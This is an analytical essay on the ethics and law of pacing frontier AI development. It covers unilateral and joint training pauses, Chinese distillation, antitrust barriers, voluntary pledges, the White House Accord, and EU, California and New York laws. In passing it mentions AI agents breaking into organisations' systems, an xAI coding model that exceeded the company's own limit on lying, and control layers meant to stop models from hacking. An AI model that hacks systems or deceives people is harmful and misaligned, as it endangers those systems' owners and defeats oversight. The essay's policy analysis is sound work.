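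The October filing also gives some reason to think the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal penalties, but it does not show that Anthropic sacrificed anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to later stages of training. Another replied that a chief executive who used a public statement as cover would invite a whistleblower to expose him. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if Anthropic let them see the original plan and publish what they found.

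In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling the company's shares. That same month, Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share sale. Karpf may be right that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests conflict, but this doesn't make the delay wrong. The public is better off if a company gains from taking a precaution. The conflict matters more when the company decides how long the precaution lasts, because outsiders then have to rely on its judgement just when more delay would be expensive.

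thezvi has a more fundamental objection. He thinks Amodei has to believe that skilled management and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level, since Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. If nobody yet knows how to control AI far more capable than people, then six weeks of better security leave the main problem where it was. This is a reason to ask for more than the delay. It isn't a reason to have started training in November.

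### When a developer's own work is too dangerous

If a developer's own work exposes people to too much risk, it must stop that work whatever its rivals do. This follows from the duty not to harm, which does not weaken when other companies neglect it. Anthropic's delay fits this reasoning quite well. A model that thieves could steal and misuse is dangerous as soon as it exists, so a company that cannot yet guard it has a reason to wait before training it. Amodei attributed the delay to the company's own standard of security and alignment, which doesn't depend on what competitors do.

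Amodei's condition for stopping altogether, that AI can't be built safely, is too narrow to capture this duty. Engineers who know how to build a safe bridge would still be wrong to open one whose bolts nobody has checked. Likewise, a developer has to stop when its present methods are too dangerous, even if it expects to find safer ones.

Even people at Anthropic disagree about how dangerous its models are. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that Hubinger, who still works there, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also says that the company has no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. His estimate covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show how much danger Anthropic's next model would add. But if even a tenth of that danger came from one company, that company would be imposing a 1% risk of human extinction,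 which hardly anyone would accept from an airline or a chemical manufacturer.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops very powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet. But staying in the race does not guarantee the lead. If Anthropic is one of three equally placed developers, the chance of a good outcome is one third of 80% plus two thirds of 60%, or about 67%. Its participation therefore raises the chance by less than seven percentage points, and that gain would disappear if its participation hurried everybody enough to lower each developer's chance of success by the same amount.

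This calculation also compares staying in the race with leaving it. A developer that waits six weeks to secure its next model has not left the race and may still lead it afterwards. An argument against leaving therefore does not show that a company may skip a delay it needs for safety.

### When the purpose is to give everyone more time

Many people in the industry think a developer has to pause only if the others do. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The view that a developer can wait for the others can't be right as a general rule, because it would let each company endanger the public for as long as another did. It is more plausible when pausing is meant to give researchers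 and governments more time before anybody builds a dangerous capability.

Suppose three developers would reach such a capability after 12, 13 and 15 months. If the leader alone delays its work by six months, the world gets the capability in month 13, only one month later than it otherwise would. If all three delay by six months, the world gets it six months later. A leader that needs six months to secure its own model gets the full benefit of waiting whether or not the others delay. But a leader that wants to give legislators six months can't do it alone, and can reasonably ask the others to join.

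The figures would change if the rivals responded to the leader's delay, but there is little direct evidence of how they do. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. But Google must have been preparing those models before Anthropic mentioned its delay to investors on 26 October. Their release shows that Google hadn't stopped, but not whether it sped up in response.

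### How Chinese developers might respond

Better estimates exist for China, the country that opponents of slowing down mention most often. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. It put them six to seven months behind the United States, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Chinese developers train models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can also buy training materials cheaply a few months after the leaders have paid full price.

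The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It calculates that Chinese developers make up about half of this lead, six and a half months, through distillation, which is training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If so, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

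ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If American companies kept building models but waited another six months to release each one to the public, Chinese developers would also have to wait for each model, and the gap might not change much. If the American companies instead used less computing power or less automation in their research, they would lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it. Anthropic took steps of both kinds in November. Holding back general releases gives Chinese developers less to copy, while delaying pretraining uses up some of the lead.

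These figures are uncertain. The gap of about seven months is based on public release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead, an adjustment that its headline figures do not seem to include. Evidence about distillation is scarce, and the companies are trying to prevent the practice. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the material that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

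Coding is a particular worry. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, and Chinese developers can train on those. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have copied most in coding and are closest to the United States there. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so an average gap of seven months may overstate the American lead in the area Amodei fears most.

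The estimate assumes that American developers slow down together. If Anthropic stops alone, Chinese companies can go on copying OpenAI and Google. ChinaTalk therefore gives good support to a joint American pause without China, but much less to the idea that one company's pause would slow Chinese developers. It also weakens the claim that American companies must wait for Beijing before agreeing to anything among themselves.

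Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities such a lead would involve, how long it would last, and how a slightly better AI model would produce military domination. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, in which the trailing state may race while the leader pauses. In that model, the trailing state stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

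### Rawls and the duty to help bring about a joint pause

A company that would pause if others did can do more than wait for them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes a natural duty of justice that requires people to support just institutions that already exist and apply to them. It also requires them to help establish just arrangements that do not exist yet, at least when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves. He calls the duty natural because it binds people whether or not they have promised anything or joined any scheme.

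Rawls had individuals and the institutions of a society in mind, but extending this to companies and a pause in AI training seems reasonable. A few companies can now impose a risk of catastrophe on everyone else, who have little say. An arrangement that let the companies slow down together, under rules the public could influence, would be more just. The people who run those companies are among the few who can help create it.

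Developers share no rule about pausing, so they can't yet accuse each other of breaking one, and May's argument about the quiet car doesn't apply to them. Rawls's duty still does, because it would require them to help create such a rule. A company therefore couldn't escape the duty by refusing to join any agreement.

Rawls's duty applies only when it doesn't demand too much, and companies could try to stretch that exception. A developer could argue that a long unilateral pause demands too much because it might lose its place at the frontier. But an offer to pause if its rivals do demands much less, because all of them would stop together and none would gain on the others. Amodei himself writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work without any of them losing commercial advantage. Some costs would remain. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed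 agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the 11 months to August 2026, and it will owe much of that money whether or not its models improve. A developer that commits to spending this much can't treat the whole expense as a reason for not pausing, since it chose to take on the obligation knowing the danger.

Another problem is that a company can safely offer to stop if every other developer in the world stops, because at least one will refuse. Tech Trenches made this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge, which it said the company would never have to keep. A serious offer would name a small group of rivals whose agreement would be enough, specify the work that would stop, and explain how each company could check the others. None of the companies seems to have published an offer that specific.

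Checking compliance is the hardest part, and without it the assurance problem remains. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. Later agreements limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions. Someone therefore has to inspect it from inside, which is the best reason for a company to admit evaluators before its rivals do.

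Companies can take other steps now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the employees' statement that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish who inside it can stop a training run, what would trigger that decision, and whether that decision would stand if competitors continued. Each company would also publish how long it takes to build and to check its systems. This would expose the company to criticism but would not require it to slow down or reveal how its models work. The four authors examined 50 older mechanisms of oversight and control and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

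### What antitrust law allows

Such steps are meant to lead to an agreement that American law may forbid. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise among developers to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions may not protect the developers, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because doing so would lead to unsafe buildings.

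The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies partial antitrust protection for joint research. It would probably cover joint work on safety methods better than an agreement to do less research on capabilities. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the antitrust obstacle in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated and verified pause. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let the laboratories discuss joint limits.

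Even a public offer to rivals carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a conference call with investors to invite its only major competitor to stop fighting over prices, though the competitor had not agreed to anything. Safety differs from prices, but a lawyer might still advise a chief executive against publicly offering to pause if a rival does. Asking the government for a law or a waiver is much safer, because American courts protect companies that lobby for rules, even rules that would reduce competition. So the companies may have a respectable reason for sending their requests to Washington instead of making each other precise offers.

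Critics see a less respectable motive for requesting an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that a joint slowdown would protect established companies from newcomers, who could not afford to comply with the same rules. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An exemption could easily be abused if it let the largest developers decide together who may train what, because they might use it to keep their customers and prices as well as to reduce danger.

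The waiver could be much narrower. It could cover only the training of models above a stated level of capability, expire after a fixed period, and exclude prices and existing products. A public agency could attend the talks and choose the evaluators, so that the companies didn't pick and pay their own. Until Congress passes such a waiver, antitrust law gives a developer a reason not to coordinate its training schedule with competitors, but no reason to start training a model it can't yet protect.

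## Common rules: voluntary pledges, laws and how much compliance to expect

Even if Congress let developers coordinate, they would need terms that still work when one of them cheats. Whoever drafts those terms faces Kugelberg and Stemplowska's question of how to frame requirements when anyone subject to them may fail to comply. The drafters can learn something from the three rounds of voluntary pledges developers have made since 2023 and from the first laws passed on frontier models.

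### Why willing developers may still not comply

Suppose developers A and B each fear an accident enough to prefer that both apply a safeguard. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A does not comply | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B face an assurance problem, in which A does better by complying if B complies and by skipping the safeguard if B doesn't. Under Askell and her co-authors' formula, A should comply if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to comply. Two companies that each put the other's chance of complying at 60% would both skip the safeguard, although each would prefer that both applied it.

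Now suppose a law imposes a fine for skipping the safeguard, with an average cost of e (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it). A should then comply if p is above (2 − e)/3. When e is 1, a one-third chance that B will comply is enough, and when e is above 2, A should comply whatever B does. So a fine too small to make a company comply regardless of its competitor can still be enough if the company thinks its competitor is likely enough to comply. Knowing that B faces the same fine also gives A a reason to raise its estimate of p.

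Rawls discussed this problem in *A Theory of Justice*, using a distinction he took from Sen. Even people with a firm sense of justice may not do their share if they suspect that others are not doing theirs. Rawls concluded that a government needs public penalties even in a well-ordered society, though it might never impose them, because they remove people's grounds for thinking that others are cheating. This improves the case for inspectors under the honour rule, even though they seemed a waste of money as long as every developer stopped training when it should. Developers that run their tests in private could all obey the rule and still doubt each other.

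Rawls also requires a just arrangement to be stable, meaning that the people who live under it should acquire motives strong enough to resist the temptation to break its rules. In later work he contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. A company doesn't develop a sense of justice as a person does, though its employees may have one and may resign if it behaves badly. An agreement between AI developers will therefore probably be closer to a truce. Because every new model can shift the balance of power between them, the agreement will need some outside support when one company pulls ahead.

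### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

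In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

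A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the 11 companies build few models of their own and have little to protect. A high score is ambiguous too, because the company might have done the same things even if it had not promised to.

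Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, since nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public. This matters more for the assurance problem than the average score does, because a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it gave its rivals no more reason to do the same than a company that did nothing.

The July version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the frontier could sign it and have very few obligations until it caught up. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the pledge to cover only models more powerful than each company's own best.

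At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made a stricter promise. By the next summit, in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider risks intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks, so for them the pledge was mainly a promise to follow their own rules. Gallagher describes how several developers strained or broke theirs. xAI, which had no framework when it made the pledge, met the deadline with a draft of mostly placeholders and took six more months to produce a fuller version. It then released the coding model that exceeded its new limit on lying. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the 50% limit.

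Google's case is less clear. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially more capable. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those it had already done on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had run additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

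The Seoul pledge was still an improvement in one respect, since critics could not have said that xAI had broken its rule if xAI had not published a number. But a company that publishes a precise limit is easier to criticise than one that only promises to act responsibly, so a pledge to publish rules rewards vague ones unless it also sets a minimum standard.

Letting a company judge its own models creates a similar problem. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, said that Anthropic's old policy put it under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a rival that knows about this pressure has less reason to believe Anthropic when it declares a model safe, even if Anthropic is being honest.

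### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

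The companies agreed to four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team would check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator would check them independently. A committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

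The companies wrote that they were committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They did not make any of the Accord's commitments conditional on what their rivals do, so in form it is a set of unilateral commitments that they announced together. A signatory that later cited a rival's failure as an excuse would contradict what it signed.

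The Accord does much less to let developers check on each other. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, whose reports go to that company's board. If B's auditor finds a serious fault, B's directors will know, but A may not. A may also not hear when the auditor finds that everything works, which A needs to know to be confident in B.

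The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The meetings could lead to a common audit. But the terms set no limit on how fast a company may advance, and in Gan's model a safety requirement achieves much less when every developer can still choose its own speed.

### What the laws add

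Three of the main laws on frontier models make compliance visible, and failure costly, in the following ways.

| Law | What makes compliance visible | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office can demand documents and test models; developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the EU can also restrict or withdraw a model |
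| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has added outside audits through SB 315. An audit doesn't depend on the company's own account, and a bad finding leaves evidence that regulators, insurers and courts can use.

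The penalties differ enormously in size. For a company with a yearly revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue, while the largest European fine, at 3%, is $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Suppose a six-week test would cost this company $1 billion in lost business. Skipping the test would still save it money even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. The European fine would make skipping the test unprofitable only if the company thought it had more than a two-thirds chance of paying it. The power to take a model off the European market is probably a stronger threat.

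Visibility also depends on how reportable incidents are defined. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report depends on the definition of a "serious incident". Under the Act, a serious incident must lead to specified kinds of harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent may break into a computer system without causing any such harm, yet the break-in could still be a valuable warning. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

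The American laws have a different weakness. California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leave most of the content to the companies. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it breaks its commitments, but little risk if it makes weak ones. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but Gallagher writes that shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document to comply with it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor checking Anthropic against that document would probably find that it had complied. OpenAI also keeps a separate framework for legal purposes.

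Legislators had a reason for leaving the content to the companies. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for officials to define the best standards, so the law's flexibility may be a strength. This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a weaker one for letting each company define the standard others will judge it by. A legislature can state the result it wants and have licensed private bodies work out the tests, as Hadfield and Clark propose.

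### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed common rules. American legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January.

Amodei offered five principles for a law on frontier developers, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in some detail:

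1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they release it, and also when they start to train it or to use it internally. They must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outside body that it authorises, tests models and audits developers. The authorities can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses unacceptable risks.
3. Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
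4. A developer must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that lacks the safeguards required for its level of capability.

This plan assumes that some companies will break the rules. The waiting period, for example, would be almost impossible to enforce from outside, because a company can secretly put a new model to work on its successor, though an evaluator inside the company could notice. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. That gives them a reason to take precautions that the legislators did not think of.

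Amodei would let states go further than the federal law in most areas. By contrast, Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House had recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks at the federal level. thezvi agrees with Amodei about the states and liability, but adds that liability isn't enough on its own because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

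OpenAI's proposal is about how capable AI should become. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, which can loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply.

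OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and one that gives 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it.

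A number like this could help with assurance, since an auditor could test every company's models on the same secret text. But further training by trial and error can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became more dangerous. OpenAI says that developers should use other evaluations as well. Under its plan, someone would still have to run the tests and stop a company that exceeds the limit, and Amodei's plan is more specific about both.

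Both proposals have critics. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's principles would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes nearly the opposite complaint. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he says Anthropic is lobbying for a law covering any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what frontier models use. A start-up that adapted a free model of that size might have to meet all the rules. The EU already uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so the choice has a precedent. But Amodei says his principles are for companies at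 or near the frontier. If Sacks describes the lobbying accurately, Anthropic should explain why it wants a threshold so far below that.

### Estlund and the requirement that nobody will meet

Legislators who choose between such plans have to decide how much weight to give developers' likely behaviour. David Estlund argued in *Utopophobia* (2019) that people can be bound by a requirement even if they are unwilling to meet it. In one of his examples, Bill is too selfish to bring himself to stop dumping his rubbish by the side of the road. Even if we are certain that Bill will continue, we can still hold that he ought to stop. The same applies to a whole society of people like Bill, because their selfishness doesn't excuse them just because they all share it.

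The obvious reply is that a rule doesn't protect anyone if no one follows it. If every developer secretly broke a law against training above a certain level, the public would face the same danger as before and might feel safer than it should.

Estlund can accept this, because he separates what people ought to do together from what they should do given that they will fail at part of it. Perhaps we ought to set up a demanding institution and comply with it. It doesn't follow that we should set it up if we won't comply, since that may be worse than setting up a more modest one. The developers ought to adopt the honour rule and keep it, but a legislature that expects them to cheat should pass the inspection rule instead. The companies would still be at fault for making inspectors necessary.

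So the reply is right about which law to pass but wrong about what developers owe. People who take the realistic-utopian approach need the reply because they would otherwise recommend arrangements that fail. They also need Estlund's point, or they could conclude that nobody may require companies to do whatever they refuse to do.

### What level of compliance to assume

This leaves legislators with Kugelberg and Stemplowska's question of what level of partial compliance they can assume without being arbitrary. The 53% average in Wang and colleagues' study measures public evidence of compliance with vague promises that nobody enforced, so it doesn't answer that question. The same companies might behave quite differently under a rule with audits and large fines. Compliance depends partly on the rule, so legislators can't settle on a level first and then design a rule to match.

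This is close to the views of Rawls and Rousseau. Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain that both thought taking people as they are is not a tight constraint, because people who live under just institutions will come to comply with them. The difficulty is getting the institutions started. For AI, that suggests assuming the behaviour that a rule would produce after a few years of enforcement, and protecting the public against worse behaviour until then.

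Legislators also have to distinguish what companies can't do from what they won't do. In Kugelberg and Stemplowska's example, morality can't require the average person to run a four-minute mile. Similarly, RAND judges that nobody can yet provide its highest level of security, so a law ordering every developer to provide it by next month would be pointless. A law could still forbid training models that need such security. Every frontier developer can also publish a safety report or admit an auditor. If legislators expect little compliance with those duties, they should raise the penalties before considering weaker duties.

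When any one developer could cause a catastrophe by ignoring a safeguard, the chance that all of them comply matters more than the average compliance rate. Suppose there are five frontier developers, each with a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is only about 77%. A 95% compliance rate would be a success for most purposes, such as labelling AI-generated images. For the gravest dangers, legislators need rules that work on even the least willing company, and protection for when those rules fail, such as incident reports that arrive early enough for others to act.

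### When companies cite their own unwillingness

G. A. Cohen's objection to Rawls concerned skilled workers who make higher pay necessary by refusing to work without it. Cohen proposed testing an argument by asking whether it still justifies its conclusion when the people it describes make it themselves. For example, a friend might tell a kidnapped child's parents that they will get the child back only if they pay, but a kidnapper who says the same thing is announcing his own choice.

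One argument for Congress passing a weaker law is that developers will evade a strict one, and a law they evade protects no one. A legislative adviser can make this argument in good faith, but when a developer's lobbyist makes it, the prediction of evasion is partly a statement about what the lobbyist's own company intends.

Companies usually point to their rivals' unwillingness to comply. This is a real defence because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, each company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. But suppose three developers each tell Congress that a six-week test is unrealistic because the other two won't comply. All three may be telling the truth about the others, yet the obstacle consists entirely of choices made by those same three companies.

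A company can also blame its investors. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would drop their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht expected that the investors and suppliers who pay for training runs would not tolerate anything that reduced their returns. Managers under such pressure have less freedom than Cohen's workers. But they chose these investors and decided how much to spend, so they can't treat all of the pressure as external.

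Some recent statements do better by rejecting the excuse that Cohen's objection targets. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin giving the public confidence in its work. He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Anyone can now hold OpenAI to that position.

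Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block his own company's models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier version of the proposal, in which he compared this power to the aviation regulator's authority over aircraft. Someone trying to avoid restraint wouldn't ask for it, so the request counts in his favour, at least if Anthropic's lobbyists are seeking the same law.

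But he also tells legislators that stopping or pausing AI development is "infeasible", because authoritarian states must not build AI first. A pause is also hard to achieve partly because leading American developers, including Anthropic, don't intend to stop. Legislators who want to know how much is feasible should ask each company what it would do if the law bound its rivals too, and set aside any obstacle that the company could remove by changing its own plans.

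Amodei proposes a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which it calls a first step. Competition may explain the difference, since a company that waited three months alone could fall behind. But if it takes 60 days to find out whether a new model is safe to use in this way, Anthropic needs 60 days too, whether or not its rivals wait.
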